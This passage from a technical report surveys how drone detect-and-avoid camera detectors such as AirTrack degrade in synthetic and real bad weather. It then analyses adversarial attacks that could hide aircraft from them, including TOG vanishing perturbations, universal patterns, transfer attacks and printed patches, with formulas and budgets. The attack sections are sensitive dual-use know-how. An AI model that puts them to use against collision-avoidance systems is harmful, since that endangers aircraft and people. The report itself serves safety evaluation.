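Their YOLOv5 model, trained only on clear images, fell from an AP of 95.6 to 4.8 in the thickest fog. Recall dropped from 92% to 38% by the third of the ten fog levels. Their method of adding fog exaggerates these losses somewhat, because it makes the fog thickest at the centre of the image, whatever the distance to the drone, and the operators of the camera turret had kept the drone near the centre. When the team spread the fog evenly, the loss at the lightest level was less than half as large, although performance still collapsed at the heavier levels.

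Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that fog causes missed detections but does not shift the remaining boxes, whose average overlap with the true boxes stayed near 0.75 at every fog level. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average includes only correct detections and so leaves out any box that drifts below the 0.5 overlap threshold.

Distance-dependent fog is closer to what a drone would meet. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, wrote with sense-and-avoid in mind, though they also used existing pictures of small drones. They used a neural network to estimate the depth of each part of the image, scaled the depths so that the farthest point was at 1, and mixed each pixel with the colour of the fog:

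I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the clear pixel, I is the foggy one, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the scaled depth and t is the share of the original contrast that remains. The five values of β tested, from 0.4 to 3.6, leave 67%, 45%, 20%, 9% and 3% of the contrast at the farthest point. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so the heaviest setting puts the farthest parts of the scene beyond the visibility limit.

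As the fog thickened, recall fell much faster than precision, so the detectors missed drones far more often than they reported drones that weren't there. The tracker could not make up for the lost detections. Pouladi and colleagues scored it with MOTA, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false detections and identity mix-ups) to true objects. In one video, the tracker's MOTA with the smallest detector, trained on clear images, was 1.00 in clear air, 0.98 in the lightest fog, 0.27 at β = 1.6 and 0 at β = 3.6.

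Rain can also severely degrade detection. Munir and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions*, tested drone detectors in simulated rain, noise and motion blur. YOLOv5's score fell from 95.6 to 47.9 in torrential rain and to 21.9 under heavy motion blur, as quoted by Levy Birkental and colleagues. Fog can have little effect in one study and destroy detection in another because researchers choose how thick to make it. The β values can't be compared across studies because each team measures depth on its own scale.

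Aircraft are also easier to detect in synthetic fog than in real fog of the same thickness, because the formula is applied to a photograph that already contains sensor noise and shrinks the noise along with the aircraft's contrast. Suppose an aircraft is 20 steps darker than the sky and the noise is 2 steps, a ratio of 10. Synthetic fog with t = 0.3 reduces the difference to 6 steps and the noise to 0.6, so the ratio is still 10, apart from a little rounding error. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the fog has weakened the light, so the noise would still be about 2 steps and the ratio would fall to 3. Since most of the information survives synthetic fog, a network that fails on it may be failing because the images look unfamiliar.

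### Training on corrupted images

Training on corrupted images helps, as expected if unfamiliar images are a large part of the problem. Levy Birkental and colleagues made half of the training images foggy, which raised AP from 22.9 to 82.9 at the fifth of their ten fog levels. On clear images, this lowered the score by about 9% under a stricter version of AP, which averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. By that measure, the retrained model's score still fell from 51.5 in clear air to 9.3 in the thickest fog.

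Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and use a second network to remove the fog from each frame. Pouladi and colleagues found that this helped detectors that had only seen clear images, but training on foggy images gave more consistent gains, and combining the two sometimes made results worse. For one mid-sized detector trained on a set of images that was half foggy, the tracking score in the heaviest fog fell from 0.58 on the raw video to 0.11 after fog removal. A restoration network can erase or reshape a faint speck while making the overall picture look better.

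These gains come from tests in which the same software made the fog for training and for testing. Arsenos and colleagues ran a harder test on 10,641 images from real flights, where YOLOv5 scored 37.3 without the extra training and 48.6 after training on the AOT-C corruptions. This is the best evidence that training on synthetic corruptions helps on real air-to-air images. However, YOLOv5 had scored 64.6 on clean AOT images. Its score without the extra training was therefore 27 points lower on the new flights, a drop more than twice its average loss under the benchmark's corruptions, and the extra training recovered only about two fifths of that drop. The two sets of images probably differ in much besides weather, such as the camera, the scenery and the size of the targets.

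In a talk at the Robotics Institute of Carnegie Mellon, AirTrack's university, the doctoral student Rebecca Martin reported more discouraging results. She described tests of a leading DAA model in lighting and weather that its training data did not cover. Transforming the images before detection and training more robustly raised recall by up to seven times under strong assumptions, but the benefit was marginal under assumptions closer to real deployment.

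### Using several frames in bad weather

Using several frames can also help a detector cope, because weather and noise change from moment to moment while an aircraft persists. *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, is the most direct test. The researchers filmed people, vehicles and animals in real wind, rain and haze, mostly with fixed cameras 30 m above grassy dunes. The targets were not aircraft, but they were about the right size, averaging 12 to 19 pixels across.

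They compared two versions of the same detector, YOLOv8. The standard version takes one colour image, which the network receives as three layers for red, green and blue. The other version puts a grey image from a different moment into each layer, with one second between frames. Neither had trained on severe weather. Their AP scores were:

| Conditions | One frame | Three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, smallest objects | 56 | 78 |
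| Wind above 35 km/h | 41 | 74 |
| Rain, about 5 mm an hour | 67 | 78 |
| Haze | 59 | 81 |

The single-frame detector's score of 67 in rain is doubtful, because the text gives 61 as its highest score in any condition, and 67 is higher than its score for any individual object size in rain. If the true score is lower, the advantage of using three frames is larger.

The three-frame version held up because it could combine appearance with movement. A walking person changes position within a second, while a swaying bush stays in place and a raindrop is gone by the next frame. A traditional method that uses movement alone, comparing three frames and marking whatever has changed, gave so many false alarms that Van Lier and colleagues did not report its AP.

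For objects under 10 pixels across, haze training raised the three-frame detector's score from 66 to 77, while the single-frame detector's score changed little, from 42 to 39. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that a single hazy image of such a small object doesn't contain enough information to learn from.

Their scoring was also more forgiving than usual, because they enlarged every box to at least 15 pixels on each side and accepted an overlap of 0.25. The 4-by-4 box that was one pixel out in each direction would then score 0.77 and count as correct. This suits small targets, but the scores cannot be compared with those of AOT-C. The samples are small, with 79 annotated frames of rain and 99 of wind, and the scenes differ between conditions. The table is therefore better evidence about the two detectors than about which weather is worst.

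A drone would get less from the extra frames than a fixed camera does. At 60 knots it travels 31 m in the second between frames, and the software has to cancel the resulting movement of the background. An intruder on a collision course also lacks the sideways movement that revealed the people in the dunes. But it persists across frames, and averaging aligned frames preserves a steady speck while reducing random noise by a factor of about 1.7 for three frames and 3.2 for ten. YOLOv5 and DETR process one frame at a time, so they may lose more performance in AOT-C than a detector like AirTrack, which uses two.

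### Searching for the worst conditions

All of these tests measure performance in conditions that researchers chose in advance, and most of the results are averages. The same is true of comparisons on simulated data such as *AVOIDDS*, whose 72,000 images of intruder aircraft are sorted by weather and lighting. An operator also needs to know which combination of conditions is the most dangerous, which may be one that nobody thought to test.

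*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) automates the search for such combinations and uses AirTrack as one of its test cases. The name refers to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work reliably. The method treats the detector as a black box and records only whether it failed on each image sequence.

The search covers 1,440 combinations of three times of day, four levels of cloud cover, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather. A language model picks one option from each category, such as twilight, overcast, an industrial area, summer and heavy rain. OpenAI's GPT-4o then generates a matching scene from templates based on real airport footage. Software adds an aircraft that follows a recorded track, AirTrack processes the result, and the language model uses the outcome to choose the next test.

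AutoODD runs a set of Gaussian processes alongside the language model, one for each category. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses past tests to predict the result of an untried one and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It treats similar conditions as likely to give similar results. AutoODD measures similarity by converting each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related phrases have similar embeddings. On a set fraction of steps, 10% in the main experiments, a choice from the Gaussian processes overrides the language model's. The paper describes this choice in two ways. In the algorithm, it is the combination with the highest predicted chance of failure, weighted by how likely the conditions are in practice, which would concentrate testing on known weak spots. In the discussion, it is the combination with the greatest uncertainty,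 which would direct testing towards finding new weak spots.

The team first tried AutoODD on a network that read coloured handwritten digits, where they could create failures by leaving some digits or colours out of the training data. AutoODD worked best when the failures had a pattern, such as every digit in one colour, and worse when the team removed ten digit-and-colour pairs at random. On AirTrack, it found failures faster than random sampling did, and found many more than the language model did without the overrides. The fixed overrides also worked better than letting the language model choose when to consult the Gaussian processes, partly because the model sometimes repeated tests when given that choice.

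One observation in the logged search on AirTrack is that heavy rain and fog were the worst conditions. In AOT-C, by contrast, both did little harm, though to different detectors. One possible explanation is that AutoODD combines conditions, so that rain comes with twilight and a cluttered industrial background, while AOT-C applies one corruption at a time. Another is that the generated images contain oddities that confuse AirTrack and would not occur in a real storm. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer do not check the failures against real flights in similar weather, so both explanations remain open.

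AutoODD's aircraft results appear only as a graph of failures found against tests run, with a few example images and no failure rate for each condition. An operator could test all 1,440 combinations if each image were easy to make, so a guided search would be more useful with a longer list. A person still has to write that list, and AutoODD cannot find a failure in a condition missing from it. It also searches only for weather, light and scenery that make the detector fail, and never adjusts individual pixels.

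## Optimised changes to the digital image

An attacker can use the calculation that trains a network to find, for every pixel in an AirTrack frame at once, whether to make it lighter or darker. Testing the pixels one at a time would take impractically long.

Training calculates how the network's error, called the loss, would change if each parameter rose slightly. These derivatives form the gradient, and training moves each parameter a small step against it. An attacker can extend the same calculation back to the image to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, then change the pixels instead of the parameters.

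### Step and project

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, applied this to object detectors. The name stands for targeted adversarial objectness gradient, and "objectness" is a detector's score for whether a box contains any object at all. Their attack repeats one update:

x′(t+1) = Π[x′(t) − s × sign(g)]

Here x′(t) is the altered image after t steps, g is the gradient of the attacker's chosen loss, and s is the step size. Taking only the sign of the gradient moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the L-infinity budget allows.

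Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 (8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1 and took ten steps of about 2/255 each. A pixel that starts at 200 and always has the same gradient sign goes to 198, 196, 194 and 192, then stays at 192. If the sign changes on a later step, the pixel moves back.

The choice of loss decides what kind of error the attack causes. YOLOv3, the main detector Chow and colleagues attacked, trains on a loss with parts for whether an object exists, where it is and what it is. For the vanishing attack, they compute this loss as if the correct answer were an empty list. With no objects to locate or label, only the penalty on each candidate box's objectness score remains, so each step of the attack lowers those scores. For fabrication, they take the detector's original output as the correct answer and raise the loss instead of lowering it, which fills the image with false boxes.

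The attacks were tested on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects. The vanishing attack cut YOLOv3's mean average precision across all object classes from 83.4 to 0.3, and the fabrication attack cut it to 1.4. Under the vanishing attack, the score of another detector, SSD512, fell from 79.8 to 9.9.

Unoptimised changes to an image do much less damage than optimised changes of the same size. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) compares the two on PASCAL VOC. At strengths up to 2, attacks did substantial damage while ordinary disturbances did none. At strengths of 4 and above, attacks left average precision close to 0.

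### Lowering a peak in a heatmap

The vanishing objective is easy to adapt to AirTrack, even though AirTrack has no candidate boxes to suppress. The attacker treats "no aircraft" as the correct answer, so the target score is zero in all 78,000 cells of the heatmap. If the heatmap has no peaks, the other four maps do not matter.

The focal loss that helps AirTrack learn from mostly empty frames would also help the attacker. For an empty cell with score p, the penalty is −p^α × log(1 − p). With α at 2, a common setting, the gradient on a cell's raw score is about 100,000 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. A single cell at 0.5 would therefore outweigh all the other cells combined, even if they all scored 0.01. Without the focal weighting, the factor would be only 50, and nearly all of the attack's gradient would come from sky that already looks empty.

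Hiding a real aircraft should also be easier than creating a false one. AirTrack has two detectors and a classifier, and the attacker has to defeat only one of these three components to hide an aircraft, but a false aircraft has to get past all of them.

AirTrack's frame alignment may make a fixed pattern less effective if the pattern relies on exact pixel positions in both frames. The pattern stays at the same place in each frame while the background moves. When AirTrack warps one frame to line up the backgrounds, it shifts that frame's copy of the pattern by an amount that depends on how the drone has just moved.

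Attacks on heatmap detectors exist outside aviation. In *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) built a detector for ground targets in infrared images, using a network that classifies a 40-by-74-pixel window as it slides across the frame. They changed only the windows that contained targets, using a single gradient step, and report that performance fell by more than 40%. But each window has 2,960 pixels, about three times the area of the largest objects in AOT, so the attack could change far more pixels than a distant aircraft would cover.

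### What the attacker needs

An attack like TOG requires the model's parameters to compute the pattern, but only access to the image stream to apply it. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO point out in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that an attacker can obtain the parameters and the access at different times. The parameters might come from an insider, a theft or captured hardware, or from the developer's website if the model is open source. The researchers consider success unlikely against military systems, which have encryption and access controls.

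An attacker who can rewrite a drone's video also has simpler options, such as freezing it or erasing a distant aircraft by copying neighbouring sky over a few dozen pixels. Erasing it this way requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker must find the aircraft in every frame, in effect by running a detector of their own. A pattern that covers the whole frame avoids this step because it works wherever the aircraft is.

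Time also limits these attacks. Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model* notes that most methods must restart their optimisation for each new image. Chow and colleagues' per-image vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds on a desktop graphics card against a lightweight version of YOLOv3. A detector running at ten frames a second leaves the attacker 0.1 seconds per frame, and AirTrack's frames are much larger than PASCAL VOC's photographs.

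A universal perturbation avoids the need to compute a new pattern for each image. Chow and colleagues built theirs from 12,800 training images, adding a small change for each image and clipping the total to the budget. Computing the pattern took eight hours for the light version of YOLOv3, and applying it then took about a thousandth of a second. It was weaker than the per-image attack, reducing the standard YOLOv3 to 14.2 points and SSD512 only to 46.2. Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because it needs no access to the model once the pattern is finished, but they computed the pattern from the victim's own parameters, so it is white-box for the purposes of this report.

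Nobody watches a delivery drone's video as it flies, so hiding the pattern from people helps the attacker only if someone reviews the recording. An automatic check is a bigger threat to the attacker. Van Lier and colleagues say that their pattern adds fine detail that a real lens would blur away, which shows up in a frequency analysis or as a larger compressed file. Clear sky would make the pattern even more obvious, because changes of up to 8 steps far exceed the sky's normal variation.

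Checking the detector's output is less promising. The monitoring method in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* identified fabrication and mislabelling attacks perfectly at strengths of 4 and above. It got slightly worse at identifying vanishing attacks above that strength, because it examines detected objects and these attacks remove them. In DAA, an empty result is also normal, since most frames contain no other aircraft.

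### A toy model of a tiny target

A much simplified detector helps explain why tiny targets might be easy to hide. Suppose the score at one output is a weighted sum of the pixels in its receptive field, the area of the image that can influence that output, and that all the weights have the same magnitude w. Some are positive and some negative, so an even background cancels out, but the weights on the target all have the sign that makes its contrast raise the score.

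A target of n pixels with contrast c then adds w × n × c to the score. An attacker who can change each of the N pixels in the receptive field by ε picks the sign of each change to lower the score, and removes w × N × ε. The ratio of the two is

(N × ε) / (n × c).

| | Distant aircraft | Nearby car |
|---|---|---|
| Target pixels | 25 | 5,000 |
| Contrast | 20/255 | 60/255 |
| Receptive field | 64 × 64 | 256 × 256 |
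| Target's contribution | 500 | 300,000 |
| Attack of 2/255 over the whole field | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Attack divided by target | 16 | 0.44 |
| Attack of 2/255 on the target only, divided by target | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Changes too faint to see have 16 times as much effect on the detector's output as the aircraft does, but they cancel less than half of the car's contribution, even though the car's receptive field is 16 times larger. To cancel the aircraft's contribution completely, the attacker would need to change only 500 of the 4,096 pixels in its receptive field, by one intensity step each.

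Nearly all of this power comes from changing the background. Changing only the aircraft's own 25 pixels removes a tenth of its contribution, because each pixel can change by only 2 steps against a contrast of 20. An attacker who can alter only the aircraft's surface therefore loses most of this advantage, although paint can change a pixel by more than 2 steps.

Random changes have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If each of the 4,096 pixels moves up or down by 2 steps at random, the total is typically about 2 × √4,096 = 128, a quarter of the aircraft's contribution and 1/64 of the optimised attack's total.

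The assumption of equal weights favours the attacker, because training should teach a detector to rely mostly on pixels close to the target, and distant ones may have weights near zero. With a budget of 2/255, the attack can still cancel the aircraft's signal if the weights outside the aircraft average at least 1/18 of those on it. With 8/255, they need to average only about 1/110. Researchers would have to measure whether the weights in a real aircraft detector reach these values.

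The model also assumes that the score changes linearly, in proportion to each change in the image. Osahor and Nasrabadi recount that deep networks were first thought to be vulnerable to such attacks because they are extremely non-linear, and that Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that they are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Both explanations have some support. Real networks are close to linear for small changes, which is why a single gradient step works, but they are less linear for larger ones, so the gradient has to be recomputed along the way. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared one step with ten by rerunning TOG's vanishing attack on YOLOv3 with a budget of 10/255. One step lowered mean AP by 24%, and ten steps lowered it by 39%.

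The role of the receptive field is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found two-stage detectors harder to attack than one-stage detectors, partly because their receptive fields are smaller, as the toy model predicts. But in their own tests of a different attack, DETR lost only 8% when the attacker knew its parameters, the least of seven detectors. The toy model predicts that DETR would be the easiest to attack, because its transformer draws on the whole image.

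### One pattern at eight distances

The TNO experiment is the closest published test to the long-range case, although its targets are ground vehicles. Van Lier and colleagues used public footage of military and civilian vehicles, each driving round a 100 m circle at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 m, filmed in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night. They trained YOLOv3 to find the vehicles, then used TOG's method to compute one vanishing pattern for the whole frame. They call this a "patch", but it is a universal perturbation.

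They first tested different budgets on the daytime infrared footage. Without a pattern, the detector had a mean AP of 0.59 (on a scale from 0 to 1, at an overlap of 0.5) and a recall of 70%. A budget of 4/255 lowered AP to 0.39 but left recall at 72%, so the detector did not miss more vehicles. Recall fell to 37% at 6/255 and 4% at 8/255. The team chose 8/255 because the pattern became noticeable at 9/255.

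To find out whether distance matters, they computed a pattern from vehicles at 1,500 m only and applied it to the other seven distances:

| Distance | AP without pattern | AP with pattern | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
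| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.07 | 89% |

The paper's abstract gives a median reduction above 95%, but the median of these seven results is 90%. Random noise with the same budget left mean AP at 0.55. Shuffling the pixels of the trained pattern, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, left mean AP at 0.46, so almost all the damage came from the arrangement.

The pattern worked across a range in which a vehicle's apparent width changes by a factor of 4.5, so an attacker does not need to know an intruder's distance in advance. The table is weaker evidence that small targets are easier to hide. The percentage reductions show no steady trend out to 3,500 m, and the near-total reductions beyond that start from low scores, with an AP of 0.10 at 4,500 m before the pattern was applied. The largest absolute loss, 0.77, was at 1,000 m, where the detector had been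 most reliable. For a drone, the equivalent would be the last several hundred metres of an approach, where a system like AirTrack normally keeps track of an intruder.

These distances do not translate directly to a drone's camera, because apparent size also depends on the lens. The scenery is also easier for an attacker than it would be in flight, because a fixed camera filmed every vehicle against similar ground, whereas a drone's background changes continuously.

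YOLOv3 takes three colour layers, so the team copied each grey frame into all three and let the pattern differ between them. A camera that outputs a single grey value per pixel cannot output such a pattern, so the attacker would have to insert it after the software has made the copies.

Van Lier and colleagues also computed patterns from two vehicle types and tested them on the other seven, for each kind of footage. They then applied each pattern to footage from the other sensors. The table gives the average reduction in AP:

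| Pattern computed on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Visible light matters most for a DAA camera, and the attack was weakest there, even on the kind of footage it was made for. AP fell from 0.70 to 0.19, though one vehicle, an armoured personnel carrier, still had an AP of 0.41, down from 0.92. The attack did poorly when moved to a different kind of footage, but the team trained a separate YOLOv3 for each kind, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the sensor from the effect of changing the network.

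### Are small objects easier to hide?

Broader evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested 26 detectors on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and sorted the results by object size. Their "small" objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, like nearly everything in AOT. The attack, called EBAD, used a budget of 10/255, and they computed it on a group of known detectors before applying it to the rest. These are the percentages of AP that some of the detectors lost when the group was Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3:

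| Detector | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, deeper version | 27% | 14% |
| DETR | 28% | 18% |
| RTMDet-L | 17% | 5% |
| Grounding DINO, smaller version | 14% | 4% |
| YOLOv3 | 21% | 22% |

Most detectors lost far more of their AP on small objects than on larger ones. YOLOv3 was an exception. The TNO experiment used YOLOv3, which may be why its results show no clear trend with distance.

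Two features of the survey weaken its support for the toy model. EBAD makes detectors mislabel objects rather than miss them, and a DAA system that labels a helicopter as an aeroplane would still avoid it. The results are also percentages of each detector's original score. Detectors usually start with lower scores on small objects, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage. Random noise of the same size lowered these detectors' scores by 2 to 6% overall, but Nguyen and colleagues do not break down that result by object size, so some of the gap may come from the detectors being generally fragile on small objects rather than from the optimisation.

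The way networks process images may also explain the gap. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova et al., 2026) describes how convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps, so a target of a few pixels can fade or disappear in the deeper layers. A pattern that covers the whole frame does not have this problem because it is present in every part of every map.

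Infrared work with targets that small has mostly tested corruptions instead of gradient attacks. In *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one network to choose the most harmful corruption for each image and a second to detect targets despite it. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap scores of five existing detectors by 73 to 81%. Their own detector's score fell by 67%, so the training helped only a little with noise. The first network can choose among types of noise, blur and contrast change but cannot set individual pixels, so the results show how fragile such detectors are but do not measure the effect of an optimised attack.

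### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker without the drone's model must compute the pattern on a substitute. Results with TOG suggest this is hard even when the substitute is nearly identical. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, tried TOG's vanishing images on two implementations of YOLOv3. Mean AP fell from 78.7 to 17.2 on the implementation that came with TOG, but only from 75.8 to 66.9 on the other.

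Newer attacks transfer much better, as these reductions in mean AP from the same benchmark show. EBAD again causes mislabelling, and OSFD causes errors of any kind:

| Detector | EBAD, aimed at YOLOv3 | OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75% | 91% |
| DETR | 54% | 90% |
| YOLOX | 12% | 84% |
| DINO | 5% | 27% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO, a recent detector built from transformers throughout, but not for two other detectors that use transformers. OSFD reduced DETR's AP by about 90%, and it reduced the AP of a Mask R-CNN that uses a transformer to extract image features by 86%. When the team computed OSFD on that Mask R-CNN instead of YOLOv3, DINO's loss rose from 27% to 40%, which suggests that DINO resists the attack partly because it is unlike the substitute.

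The benchmark probably overstates an attacker's success in one respect, because all of its detectors were trained on COCO, whereas an operator may train on private flight data. However, AOT is public, so an attacker could build a reasonable substitute for a detector trained on it, such as AirTrack or ViSafe. The benchmark includes no vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code.

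Transferable attacks take longer to compute. OSFD needed 44 seconds per image and EBAD 17 seconds, while a camera running at ten frames a second records a new image every 0.1 seconds. An attacker would therefore need a universal perturbation, which is computed once and applied to every frame. The one universal attack in the benchmark, which creates false objects, lowered AP by only 2 to 19%.

Simple image processing can also undo much of an attack's effect. AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors, cut DETR's mean AP to 13.2 when the image stayed at the size the attack used. When Winter and colleagues resized the altered image to its original dimensions, DETR's mean AP rose to 66.6, compared with 80.3 without an attack. ViSafe shrinks its camera frames before detection, so a pattern inserted at the cameras would have to survive that step. Shrinking would largely average out fine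 patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel.

### No direct test on air-to-air images

No published study appears to have run an optimised attack on air-to-air images such as those in AOT, AVOIDDS or Det-Fly, Zheng and colleagues' set of pictures of a small drone. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research that specifically addressed attacks on small objects or defences for them.

Two papers on related attacks do not test camera-based detection of other aircraft. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that turn a drone's radio signals into images, tested in an office with idle drones at fixed distances. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) presents a white-box patch attack that can steer a drone by manipulating the neural network that controls its flight.

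The missing experiment would not be difficult to set up, because *AVOIDDS* already pairs its labelled images with a simulator that flies the avoidance manoeuvre. Researchers could therefore measure how an attack changes the number of near mid-air collisions as well as AP. To test the toy model, they would need to compare targets of different sizes under the same budget, with the changes spread over the whole frame in one run and confined to the aircraft in another.

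## Patterns on the intruding aircraft

An attacker who cannot alter the drone's images could stick a printed pattern on the intruder. The toy model of a tiny target suggested that this loses most of the advantage of a digital attack. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of patches on car roofs, treats a printed attack as weaker than a digital one because the attacker can change only a small part of the image.

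The available measurements of printed patches come from cars, road signs and pedestrians, not from aircraft in flight.

### Computing a patch that survives printing

A printed patch will appear at sizes, angles and brightnesses that the attacker cannot predict. Attackers usually prepare for this with expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the software changes the patch's size, angle and brightness at random, pastes the patch onto the target in a training picture and runs the detector. It then uses the gradient to adjust the patch's colours slightly to lower the target's detection score. After thousands of steps, the patch works reasonably well on average across these changes.

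Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used this method to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images. For each picture, their software lowered

L = S + 0.01 × NPS + 2.5 × TV.

S is the highest objectness score in the picture, and the other two terms keep the pattern printable and smooth.

Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 255, 0, 255 has a total variation of 765, while 0, 0, 255, 255 has 255. The term therefore favours larger blotches, which survive blur and distance better than fine detail. Woo and Lee varied the term's weight for strips pasted beside cars. With no smoothing, the strips lowered the cars' objectness scores by 33%. The reduction was 81% with a weight of 1, but 47% with a weight of 40, because the pattern had become almost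 a single colour.

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Most researchers use a standard list of colours, but Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured their own printer's colours by printing and scanning a chart of 216. The results were 46% less saturated than requested. Restricting the pattern to the measured colours made it more effective against three of six segmentation models (which label each pixel by the kind of object it shows) and less effective against two of four detectors. For AirTrack, which takes greyscale frames, only the brightness of each colour would matter.

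A pattern is much less effective when it has to work from every view. Shrestha and colleagues took 24 pictures and computed a separate printable pattern for each one. All 24 patterns hid their vehicles from the segmentation model SegFormer-B0. A single pattern computed for all vehicles and viewpoints hid 42% of the vehicles. An intruding aircraft would need a single pattern for all views, because its paint cannot change from frame to frame.

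### Results on vehicles seen from above

Woo and Lee printed a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 m and filmed real cars from a height of about 40 m, then from a drone at 60 m. From 40 m, the cars' average objectness score with the patch was 20 to 34% of its value without it. From 60 m, it was 21%, 51% and 75% for three combinations of car and lighting.

The published results compare the printed patches only with bare cars, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the roof. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score to about 71% of its original value. The 75% result from 60 m is therefore no better than a random pattern might achieve, while the other results are clearly stronger. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the car, because that depends on the detection threshold.

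Woo and Lee also placed strips on the ground around the car. These were the most effective patches in the digital tests, lowering objectness by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. This fits the toy model, in which most of the attacker's power comes from changing the background. In the street, the strips worked less well than the roof patch, leaving 43% and 75% of the original score. Woo and Lee attribute this to small placement errors and changes of viewpoint. An attacker has no equivalent surface beside an aircraft in flight.

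To measure the effect of target size, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EVD4UAV*, collected 6,284 drone images of vehicles from heights of 50, 70 and 90 m. They pasted patches onto the roofs digitally and printed none. The table gives the AP of a YOLOv8 detector when the attacker knew its parameters:

| Patch width in the image | From 50 m | From 70 m | From 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98 | 99 | 99 |
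| 50 px | 34 | not tested | not tested |
| 40 px | 35 | 10 | not tested |
| 30 px | 84 | 40 | 75 |
| 20 px | not tested | 99 | 99 |
| 10 px | not tested | not tested | 98 |

Patches 20 pixels wide had no measurable effect. Patches of 30 pixels gave mixed results, partly because the same patch covers a larger share of a car seen from higher up. Sun and colleagues computed the pattern at 50 pixels and shrank it for the smaller sizes, so a pattern computed at 20 pixels might work better. AP stayed above 90 for all three detectors they tested when random noise replaced the pattern. They also tested two patterns computed without any detector's parameters, and YOLOv8's average AP was 91 with one and 97 with the other.

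Shrestha and colleagues found a similar decline with distance, using a 2 m decal on vehicles in a simulated city. These are the shares of vehicles that SegFormer-B0 found without the decal but missed with it, viewed from nearly overhead. The widths follow from the simulated camera's focal length of 711 pixels:

| Height | Decal's width in the image | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 px | 69% |
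| 30–40 m | 36–47 px | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 px | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 px | 4% |

The attacker knew this model's parameters. Detectors were much harder to fool, even the one whose parameters the attacker knew. The optimised decals hid 3 to 7% of vehicles from the detectors, but an ordinary decal of the same size hid 1 to 5%, and optimising the pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

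Part of the effect on SegFormer-B0 came from simply covering the roof. Across all heights and angles, the printable pattern hid 13% of vehicles and a plain grey square of the same size hid 8%. At long range, a camera would record any pattern as something close to that grey square.

The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. In 21 pairs of photographs, the decal never hid a vehicle from the detector. Shrestha and colleagues calculate that the true success rate is probably below 13%, which does not rule out their simulated rate of 12%. The 21 pairs came from seven camera positions, and if only the positions count as independent tests, the same formula gives an upper limit of 35%. The only printed decal that worked did so at closer range than any in the simulation.

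The example aircraft camera has a focal length of 2,750 pixels, which allows these image sizes to be converted into distances. At 117 m, a 2 m decal on an intruder would be 47 pixels wide, the width above which most of the simulated attacks worked. At a closing speed of 180 knots, the intruder would reach that distance 1.3 seconds before a collision. To fill even 20 pixels at 700 m, a patch would have to be 5 m wide, almost twice the height of a Cessna 172.

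### From missed frames to missed stop signs

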